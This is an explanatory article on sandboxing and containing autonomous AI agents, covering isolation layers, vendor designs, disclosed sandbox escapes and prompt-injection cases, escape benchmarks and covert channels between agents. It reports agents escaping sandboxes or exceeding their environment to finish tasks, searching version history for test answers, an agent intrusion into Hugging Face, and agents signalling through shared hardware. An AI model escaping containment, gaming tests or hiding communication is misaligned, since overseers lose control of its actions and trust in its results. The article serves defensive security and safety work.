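# Sandboxing and containment of autonomous AI agents: technical limits and organisational incentives

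## What a sandbox for an AI agent does

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, programs, networks and credentials the code inside it can reach. The technique is decades older than today's AI. It keeps one bad program from damaging a whole phone or computer, and it lets security researchers watch suspected malware run (Krzyzanowski, 2020, *Application Sandboxing*, lecture notes). AI developers now apply it to agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a shell, a browser or a desktop to take many steps towards a task without a person directing each one. Containment is a broader term for everything that keeps an agent's effects within intended limits, including the people who respond to alarms.

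*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) lists several containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026, including an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

### The agent and the software around it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. Other software, which engineers call the harness, turns the text into actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people build these systems, describes the harness as the structure that determines what the model can access, how it may act and how others observe it.

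Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes when it reads a date, and to install a package (a bundle of other people's code) that handles dates. The harness sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps to list the project's files. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. Commands in later replies open the faulty file, change a few lines, fetch the package from a registry (an online store of packages) and run the project's tests. If the tests fail, the model receives the error messages and tries again, until the tests pass or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

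The commands a model issues normally run inside the sandbox, while the model itself runs outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own test software this way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a harness that sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

Even this small job can go wrong in different ways. The agent may accidentally delete a folder of test data that it took for temporary files, or install malware because the model invented a plausible package name that an attacker had already registered. When AISI released its toolkit, it described accidental damage to infrastructure as the main concern at the time.

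In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. The package's documentation might contain hidden instructions to copy the developer's private files to an outside address, and the agent, which has to read the documentation to do its job, follows them.

The last danger is that the agent bypasses the sandbox to finish its task, which can happen without a mistake or an attacker. For example, if the tests require a file that the sandbox will not let the agent download, the agent may treat the restriction as an obstacle to get around. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

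*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a design for a sandbox on Apple computers, treats the reason an agent turns hostile as irrelevant. That is sensible when deciding how strong a sandbox should be, because a deleted folder is gone whatever the cause. But different causes test the sandbox in different ways. An agent that makes a mistake runs into the sandbox's limits at random and usually stops at the first refusal. An agent following an injected instruction goes after data it is already allowed to read. An agent bent on finishing its task can try one place after another, so years of containing accidents are little evidence that a sandbox will contain it.

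### The layers, from the single process outwards

A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, for almost everything except calculation. To open a file, start another program or contact a server, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. **Process restrictions** filter these calls. If the new package's installation script tries to open the folder with the developer's private keys, the kernel blocks it. The filter has to cover every program that the agent starts. According to *Sandbox*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, package managers and test runners inherit the agent's limits. The rules are hard to write because, as Krzyzanowski points out, they must block whatever a program does not need while still letting it work, including minor tasks such as logging errors. He also notes that the standard Linux filter cannot check the text of a file name,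 so builders combine it with other mechanisms.

A **container** gives the whole job its own view of files, processes and network. If an agent deletes everything it can see, it deletes only the container's contents. But the container shares its host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on server clusters, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape. Some operators put a substitute kernel between the container and the real one for this reason. This exposes less of the host but slows down work that makes many system calls.

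A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the simulated machine from the real one. Small virtual machines, called microVMs, start in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents inside them.

All of this protects the developer's computer. Prasakis separates the boundary between the sandbox and its host from the boundary between the sandbox and everyone else, and a stronger virtual machine improves only the first. An agent in a flawless virtual machine can still attack a stranger's server if it has an open network connection.

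**File access** rules set what the agent may read and change. Usually, the agent can write only inside the project folder. OpenAI faced a trade-off when it built its Windows sandbox, because an agent with no limit on writing was unsafe and one with too tight a limit would have constantly asked for approval. Everything inside the folder is still exposed to the agent, including any passwords saved there. The repaired program also eventually leaves the sandbox, because the developer wants to use it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a local mirror of the code that sits between the agent and the production copy, so the agent's changes reach the mirror first.

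Rules on **egress**, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, protect both the outside world and the developer's data. OpenAI turns network access off by default for Codex. But the agent has to download the date package from a registry, so somebody has to write an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent can reach. This stops the agent from sending files to an unknown address. Pirch and colleagues add that the same controls must cover web browsing, email and shell commands, since an attacker will otherwise pick whichever channel has the loosest rules.

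The risk of allowing an address depends on what an agent can do there. After an outsider showed that data could leave through an approved address, Anthropic began treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because the agent can use every function of a permitted service. The registry in the example carries the same risk. According to Green, the software OpenAI's agents used to fetch packages was their only permitted way out, and it contained flaws that nobody had yet reported. Blocking traffic also hides little from the agent. In a test that restricted external access to its own model proxies, AISI found that an agent could still identify the institute, map part of its cloud systems and infer the operator's full name.

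If the registry is private, the agent needs a key, and **credentials** are a separate layer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can read any secret in its environment, even one that a secrets manager protected until it was used. A broker outside the sandbox can keep the key out of that environment. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host inserts the real key into requests to exact, approved addresses and strips it from the replies. The agent cannot leak the key because it never holds it, but it can still use the key's permissions through the broker. If the key allows publishing packages as well as downloading them, the agent can still publish. This is one reason CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

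**Monitoring** records what the other layers let through. Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) also logs the user's request, the tool calls, the approvals and the network decisions, so that staff can work out why it happened. An AI system at OpenAI examines unusual events first and passes its analysis to the security team. A strong sandbox can hinder monitoring. Anthropic's customers found that their detection software could not see inside the virtual machine that contained the agent. And if a prompt injection makes the agent send data through a permitted route, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

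The remaining control is **human response**, which can come before or after the agent acts. Beforehand, a person can approve each risky step. Anthropic's usage data showed people approving roughly 93% of such prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness, but the company also found that people paid less attention as prompts accumulated. After an alert, someone needs the authority and the time to stop the agent. Telling it to stop may not be enough. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, argues that such an order is worth little while the agent keeps its tools. People can also see a warning and fail to act on it. Green writes that an OpenAI team noticed an early sign of trouble in late May 2026 and acted only in July.

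### Why an agent differs from ordinary untrusted code

Engineers have long been able to run untrusted programs safely. A phone app, for example, declares in advance which permissions it needs, and the phone can hold it to them. An agent's needs become clear only as it works. Nobody knows at the start whether the date problem will take one package or six, or whether a test will need a database. AISI says agents are especially difficult to test because it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how proficient it will be with them and whether it will pursue goals that its operators did not intend. Pirch and colleagues add that the same written procedure can lead to different actions depending on the model and on what it has just read. Whoever writes the rules must therefore either allow more than the agent may need or accept that its work will be interrupted.

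Unlike conventional malware, which carries the methods its author gave it, an agent can also search for new ones. When a command is blocked, the agent receives the error message and can write another attempt in response. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

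How much this changes is disputed. Anthropic also says that agents still only read files, open connections and start processes, and that mature isolation software works on them. It reports that in its own products the standard components held, while the parts its engineers had built around them failed. This is a vendor's account of its own record, and it concerns products that customers already use. Prasakis cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a case in which an agent discovered and chained together several vulnerabilities to reach the internet. A component's good record against human attackers may be weaker evidence of its security when the program inside can look for new flaws itself.

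### Containment, alignment and two kinds of failure

An alternative is alignment, which means training the model to avoid harmful actions. Alignment changes what an agent tends to do, while containment limits what it can do. Training has real effects. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic found that single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts, each adapted to the last. Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible for the foreseeable future to build a model that resists all such manipulation, so they treat the model as an untrusted user whose actions the surrounding software must withstand.

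Containment cannot replace alignment either. The developer in the example has to let the agent edit the program, and no sandbox will stop it from writing a bad repair. Containment and alignment each cover part of what the other misses. This matters for capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do, because developers often run them with the usual safeguards switched off. Containment must then provide nearly all the protection while the testers are asking the agent to show its full skill.

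Containment can fail in two ways. In a boundary failure, the agent gets past a restriction that was in place, as happened at Hugging Face. In an open boundary, the restriction that people believed in was never there. For example, according to the documentation for GitLab, a software development platform, an agent's job runs unprotected by default if the sandbox cannot start, with a warning in the log. The case in which data left Anthropic's product through an approved address is also closer to an open boundary, because the filter applied its rules correctly but the rules permitted more than their writers had realised. Many people have no boundary at all. In an informal survey by Prasakis of 68 users of coding agents, drawn mostly from his own professional and university circles, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox.

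The two kinds call for different evidence. After a boundary failure, investigators need to know how hard the flaw was to find and whether anybody knew of it. An agent needs no skill to cross an open boundary, so they need to know who could have checked it and why nobody did. Both kinds also involve a choice between containment and efficiency. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and agencies from four other countries issued joint guidance on agents that urged organisations to put risk containment ahead of "efficiency gains", according to a passage quoted in TinyFish's newsletter.

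In each incident, better containment was either impossible, unaffordable, or not worth the delay to those who decided. It was impossible if no known sandbox could have held the agent while still letting it do the task. It was unaffordable if a remedy existed but the organisation lacked the staff, tools or computing capacity to use it. If the organisation had both the remedy and the resources but went ahead without using them, the decision-makers chose to avoid the delay. The last two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that is short of security staff has also decided how many to hire.

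## Coding and computer-use products: how shipped sandboxes have failed

Anyone can install a coding agent and attack it, so more failures are publicly known for commercial products than for the sandboxes AI developers use in-house. In May 2026 Anthropic published its own account of how it contains Claude in three products and which risks it had missed.

### Four designs

Claude.ai, the chat service, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container behind gVisor, a substitute kernel. No code runs on the customer's computer, so the engineers mainly had to protect Anthropic's systems and protect customers from each other. The tradeoff is that Claude loses its files when the session ends and cannot open files on the customer's machine.

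Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and needs access to files, the shell and often the network. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or going online. Anthropic reasoned that developers could judge these requests. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to them, and the engineers added a sandbox built on restrictions that macOS and Linux already provide. The sandbox confines writing to the project folder and blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. The agent can still read files freely, so the sandbox relies on the network rule to keep private files on the machine if the agent turns against its user.

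Cowork is a desktop agent for office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to know whether a shell command is safe. It therefore chose a boundary that needs no judgement from the user, a full virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected. Passwords stay in the computer's own keychain, outside the virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic rates the effect on security as minimal, since the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach.

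OpenAI's Codex has a cloud version and a local version. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the customer has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the customer has enabled internet access. The local version resembles Claude Code, with writing limited to the workspace and the network off. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going further. One option, which OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend, turns off both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, published in May 2026, permits only the restricted modes.

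Developers need to run some legitimate commands that do not work inside the sandbox, so both local coding products let a command run outside it if someone or something approves. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of this in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can get that process to run a command without them.

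### Commands misjudged as safe

Snowflake, a company that hosts business databases, released a coding agent called Cortex Code on 2 February 2026. Three days later the security firm PromptArmor reported that the agent could be made to run malware outside its sandbox. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* traces the problem to a combination of two weaknesses. Cortex ran commands on a safe list without asking the user, and the software that applied the list wrongly treated some compound commands as safe. By default, the agent could also ask to run a command outside the sandbox. The user was supposed to approve such requests, but commands wrongly treated as safe skipped that approval too.

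Hidden instructions in a code repository could let an attacker use the developer's access to Snowflake to copy or delete whole databases. The attack worked about half the time in PromptArmor's tests. In one test, the main agent advised the user not to run the malicious command after a subordinate agent had already executed it.

Snowflake confirmed the flaw on 12 February and released a fix on 28 February, 23 days after the report. The two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 16 March. The faulty command check was a coding error, while the exit from the sandbox was on by default for convenience, so that users could approve commands that needed the network. Users could switch it off, but only if they knew about it.

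Willison, in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, writes that he has seen lists of approved commands in many agent tools and does not trust them at all. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do. OpenAI's configuration for staff is less strict and lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. The published examples are narrow and only read information, such as the status of a proposed code change, so a mistake should do little harm, but the risk grows with every command someone adds to save time.

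### Files planted inside and run outside

Many programs on a developer's computer act on project files automatically. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can run small scripts when a developer saves a change, and editors load settings that start other programs. An agent confined to the project folder can write one of these scripts or settings files without leaving the sandbox, and the program that later reads it has the user's full rights.

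*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported sandbox escapes and bypasses in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google downgraded the severity of its two findings.

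The cause is closer to a design choice than a coding error. The sandbox's designers treated the project folder as the agent's to change, while the makers of the other programs assumed that its contents came from the user. One remedy, described in OpenAI's documentation, is to make some folders read-only. Codex does this for Git's folder and its own settings folders, even inside a workspace where the agent can otherwise write. The findings against Codex suggest that a list of protected folders is hard to complete, because every new tool on the machine may trust different files.

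Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer, but does not state how long the fixes took.

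Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has the longest public record of such flaws, and the press has not always described them accurately. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* presented one as a way for a programmer to lose control of a computer merely by cloning, or downloading, a project. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), the official record, which links to Cursor's own advisory, describes a narrower flaw that also required the agent to act on the project. An agent following injected instructions could write Git settings that Cursor had failed to protect, and Git would later execute them outside the sandbox. The flaw was still serious, with a severity of 8 out of 10 in Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), which gives a publication date of 13 February. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5.

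Press coverage was closer to the official records on two flaws in Cursor that Cato Networks, a security company, named DuneSlide. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) warned that one ordinary-looking prompt could break out of the sandbox without asking the user for approval. The official records support this and describe what look like two coding errors. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) reproduces the record of the first, in which the agent could influence which folder the sandbox treated as its own. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) covers the second, in which a check on file locations let the agent write a file when the check itself failed.

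Cato Networks (2026) reported the DuneSlide flaws to Cursor on 19 February, and Cursor rejected the report on 23 February. According to Anti-Abuse, Cursor argued that its threat model, the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand, did not cover misuse of the connectors that link the agent to other services. Cato objected on 26 February, and Cursor reopened the case. It fixed the flaws in version 3.0 on 2 April, 42 days after the first report. The two companies spent the first week disagreeing about whether the problem was Cursor's to solve, and nothing in the timeline points to a shortage of engineers.

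Version 3.0 also closed other gaps. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) describes another case of planted settings that ran without approval. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) records that on Macs with certain container software installed, the agent could use that software to reach the user's home folder. The second record appeared on 11 August, more than four months after the fix. Such a delay gives users time to update before attackers learn of a flaw, but users who put off the update went months without knowing what it fixed.

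### Permitted destinations

An outsider got data out of Cowork through an approved address that belonged to Anthropic itself. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to function, but those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account. A malicious document in the user's folder could therefore make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a filter inside the virtual machine that checks more than the address and accepts only requests from the user's own session. The filter had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The company does not date the report or the fix. The flaw came from the decision to base the original rule on addresses when one address offered many services.

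Codex avoids much of this by starting offline, but a user who turns on the network can easily allow more access than they intended. The feature that limits access to chosen destinations is separate and off by default, so a user who only turns on the network gets unrestricted outbound access. OpenAI's own staff work under central rules that block some destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Web search has a safer default, since Codex reads from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. In full-access mode, however, search uses live pages by default, which exposes the agent to more untrusted text when it has the fewest restrictions.

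In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-based defences detected nothing unusual because the request came from the user, and the company concedes that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. It concludes that only limits on the environment can stop such an attack, by blocking the network transfer or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

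### Approval prompts and the model that replaced them

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the term "approval fatigue" for the inattention that repeated prompts produce. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were accepting 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in May. But they rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people do read some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many users had stopped answering prompts at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Experienced users used automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

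To measure how often people approve dangerous requests, which approval rates cannot show, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than real developers because they weren't working on their own code. But that was equally true at the start of a session, so the decline is good evidence of fatigue.

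OpenAI presents its sandbox as a remedy because an agent that can work freely within limits needs to ask for approval less often. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each built a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In Codex, this reviewer is optional and sees only requests that already need approval, such as a command that must leave the sandbox. Anthropic's version, auto mode, examines each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

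Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It cited safety and higher output, reporting that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told a conference audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

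On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got past Claude Code's auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, repeats Rehberger's claim that it works 80% of the time. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, puts the rate at 60 to 80% and notes that the samples were small, with the main version succeeding in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to distinguish 60% from 80%, but they are enough to show that the attack can succeed repeatedly. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

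Willison first treated the attack as a prompt injection but accepted a reader's correction on 30 August. Claude had run ordinary-looking code in an environment that made the code do something else, and had not followed any hidden instructions. Such an attack is hard to catch for any reviewer that judges whether an action matches the user's wishes, because the action appeared to match them.

According to Crosley, Anthropic answered that protection has to come from operating-system isolation together with control of network traffic. On that view, Rehberger had found a limit of the design, not a bug. Anthropic had taken the same position in May, when it called auto mode one layer inside a sandbox and not a substitute for one. Yet its August tests compared auto mode with human approval and with no checks. The tests are good evidence that the model is a better reviewer than a tired person, but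 much weaker evidence about whether it is safe to run Claude Code without a sandbox.

### Browser and desktop agents

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and submits forms as a person would. A desktop agent may do the same with any program on the screen. Both can cause harm without touching a protected file, because much of what they can damage is on other people's servers.

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, usually stored in a cookie. The browser attaches the token to every later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the user. An agent that controls the browser can therefore act as the user without learning the password.

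Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice in her email and pay it through her bank. One message contains hidden instructions to forward her correspondence to a stranger. Running the browser in a virtual machine would not stop this. An allowlist of permitted sites would not either, because it has to include the email service for the agent to find the invoice. The forwarded message looks to the email service like any other she has sent. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but the agent reads both sites and can carry information between them.

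Coding agents inherit authority in the same way. Willison once asked Claude to test some sandboxing software, which would not run in the cloud environment where Claude was working. Claude used its access to his code repository to run the tests on GitHub's machines instead. Willison admired the solution, and it did no harm, but Claude had run code outside the limits of its own environment.

A flaw in Cursor's cloud agent let a malicious web page, in sessions with a browser, reach a control service inside the agent's container, because the service did not require authentication. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61613* (2026) lists files, passwords and GitHub access tokens among the things the page could then obtain. The container kept the attacker's code within the affected session, but a stolen GitHub token can be used from anywhere. The missing check appears to have been a coding error. Cursor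 added it on 31 March 2026, and the CVE record became public on 15 July.

OpenAI had a comparable problem with ChatGPT, which displays small web applications inside a restricted frame. Parameter Labs found a way for code in the frame to act in the surrounding page, where the user was logged in. An attacker could use a malicious shared link to steal private data from any signed-in user who opened it, or to act in their name. No agent was involved, but the attack gave access to the same kind of logged-in session that a browser agent uses. It exploited several coding errors and an overly permissive list of approved script sources. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison, writing on 31 October, thought low for such a serious flaw.

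Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run one of the few tests that cover browser use. Trajectory Labs ran coding agents through 72 hidden-instruction scenarios, ten times each, and gave every model the same browser tools. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attacks succeeded, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks that returned text. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published, so the results describe the models better than the browser products people use. The test also didn't measure the damage a successful attack could do, which depends on which accounts are open to the agent.

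Approval prompts are harder to design for a browser. Codex always asks before a connector takes an action that the connector has labelled destructive, but clicks on a web page have no such label. A click can open a message or delete it, so a person or a model has to interpret the page each time. Asking about every click would bring back approval fatigue.

Anthropic limits the agent's authority where it can. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token for a single session, with fewer rights than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. This requires a service that issues limited tokens. If a website has only one kind of login, the agent can do everything the user can. Connectors raise the same problem on the desktop. Anthropic designed Cowork so that a compromised Claude could damage only the chosen folder, but says this holds only until the user connects other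 services. It also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to work with other programs on the user's computer, and now treats them like any other software the user installs.

The simplest protection is to give the agent a separate browser with no accounts logged in. The agent could still compare prices or read the news, but it could not pay an invoice.

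## How strong isolation can be, and what it costs in useful work

Like the logged-out browser, other forms of isolation make an agent safer by limiting what it can do, and none is complete. The software that isolates an agent has flaws. Permitted services may have access to systems that the agent can't reach directly, and sandboxes on the same equipment may share more than their designers intended. An agent can also use a permitted action to cause harm. Better engineering can make flaws rarer, but the other limits come largely from connections that make agents useful or cheap to run.

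### Flaws in the isolating software

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of a container. The accompanying paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), says that no earlier benchmark had tested this systematically. In each of 18 scenarios, a model gets a shell inside a container and tries to retrieve a protected file from the host. The containers run inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes its container is still inside a virtual machine.

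According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), the most capable models escaped when the container had a well-known configuration mistake, but they solved none of the tasks that required an attack on the kernel. They did better with larger budgets, which let them try more approaches. All the successful escapes relied on weaknesses that were already public. The researchers had built the scenarios around such weaknesses, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could discover a new one.

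In August 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that an off-the-shelf virtual machine had failed to contain OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) with the words "It won't work". The tester had told the model to escape and let it work for hours, so the result is evidence of what the model can do when asked but does not measure how often it would try unprompted.

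The kind of virtual machine also matters. An ordinary one has features that a coding agent never needs, such as a display, and each adds code that may contain a flaw. A reader of Schneier's post quoted a passage, apparently from the original report, about a test on Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine designed with security in mind. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time.

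The computer scientist James Mickens says in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that his group published a paper in 2025 on new software and hardware to make it harder for AI systems to escape. He recalls that some people dismissed the danger as science fiction at the time.

### Small risks over many runs

AI developers run agents in large numbers, so even a rare failure matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox on any run, and a developer carries out 20,000 runs. The chance that the agent never escapes is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one escape is about 86%.

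Adding a mediocre second barrier greatly reduces the risk of escape if it fails independently of the first. If the second barrier fails 1 time in 100, an agent gets past both in one run out of a million, and the chance of at least one escape across all 20,000 runs falls to about 2%.

But both barriers may depend on one credential, such as an administrator's key. If an agent that breaks the first barrier always obtains the key, the second barrier fails too, and the chance of an escape returns to 86%. Even if only one break in ten exposed the key, the chance would be about 20%, ten times the figure for independent barriers.

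The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. If a sandbox has a flaw that a model can find easily, the model may find it in many runs, and agents that can communicate may tell each other about it.

Testing cannot easily show that escapes are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs end in an escape, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without one. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, and a new model would require new tests.

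### Permitted services

A service on the allowlist can undermine several barriers at once. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an agent that takes over a listed service can reach whatever that service can reach. For example, a package registry may need an internet connection to fetch packages for an offline sandbox. An agent that takes control of the registry can use the registry's connection, as OpenAI's agents did with a shared package service.

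This differs from the leak through Anthropic's approved address, where the attacker used a function that the service offered to every customer. Checking what a service is supposed to do would have revealed that problem, but it would not reveal an unknown flaw in the service's code. GitLab says that people who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry but overlook what the service itself can reach. It says automated build systems and servers that provide tools to agents have the same weakness. GitLab sells development software and has an interest in this market, but its point follows from how such networks are connected.

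An operator can close this route with a registry that holds a fixed set of packages and has no internet connection, so the agent can install only those packages. The developer in the earlier example, who needs one common package for handling dates, would probably lose nothing, while someone exploring an unfamiliar problem might have to stop repeatedly to request additions.

### The confinement problem

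The computer scientist Butler Lampson described a more basic difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* in 1973. He considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, and asked how to prevent the program from passing it on. Blocking the program's access to files and other programs is not enough. It may have a legitimate reason to send something out, such as a bill for its services, and could encode the data in the bill. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, one not intended for communication. For example, it might vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program watches for the changes.

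Covert channels exist between modern sandboxes too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes tests, reported in October 2026, in which OpenAI asked agents in separate microVMs to exchange made-up secrets. The agents had no network connection and no writable shared files, but they signalled to each other through hardware and other resources that their sandboxes shared.

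The immediate danger is limited. In most of the tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol, and most of the channels were slow. The main channel also works only if the sender and receiver cooperate, so an agent cannot use it alone to take a neighbour's data. But a hijacked agent could, in theory, send data to an attacker's program on the same machine, and network monitoring would not record the transfer. Giving each agent its own physical computer would end the hardware sharing but leave much of the hardware idle.

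The last limit of isolation is that an agent can misuse the permissions it has, a problem that resembles Lampson's bill. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can allow or block a connection to the booking service, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular cancellation.

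OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges the same limit in coding, where an agent could plant malicious code in a project it has permission to edit. OpenAI therefore also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intended.

### A stricter design tested against 74 attacks

Commey (2026) built a better sandbox for coding agents and measured both its protection and its effect on useful work. The October paper, *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published flaws to a common cause. A security check approves a name, such as a file's location, and a later step acts on whatever that name then refers to, which may no longer be the same thing.

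In Commey's design, the agent runs in a sandbox whose only route to files, programs and the network is a broker, a separate program that carries out the agent's requests. The broker identifies which file, program or address a request would actually affect, then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. Before carrying out an approved request, it checks that the target has not changed. Any program the broker starts runs in a sandbox under the same rules.

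Commey wrote scripts for 74 attacks, including reconstructions of ten publicly disclosed incidents, and ran them on a Mac against several levels of protection. He assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. The test software checked whether each attack had succeeded by looking for its effects, such as changed files or data received by a server. Commey also ran 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows to measure how much useful work was still possible.

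| Protection | Attacks blocked | Held for a person | Attacks that succeeded | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist | 8 | 0 | 66 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Full design | 58 | 14 | 2 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The command sandbox, which Commey modelled on those in commercial products, stopped ten more attacks than the allowlist alone without blocking any ordinary work. But it failed against all eight attacks that planted a file for another program to run later, the weakness behind most of the escapes that Cohen and colleagues reported. The full design blocked or held all eight, but two other attacks defeated it by sending a secret, in altered form, to an approved address. Commey included these two to show the design's limits, and they closely resemble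 the leak through the bill that Lampson described.

It is harder to know how to count the 14 attacks held for a person's approval, because no human took part in the experiment. A simulated reviewer approved every request made during ordinary operations. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, so much of the protection depends on the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers might be more careful than Anthropic's testers were, because the broker shows them the file a request would actually affect, but the experiment did not test this.

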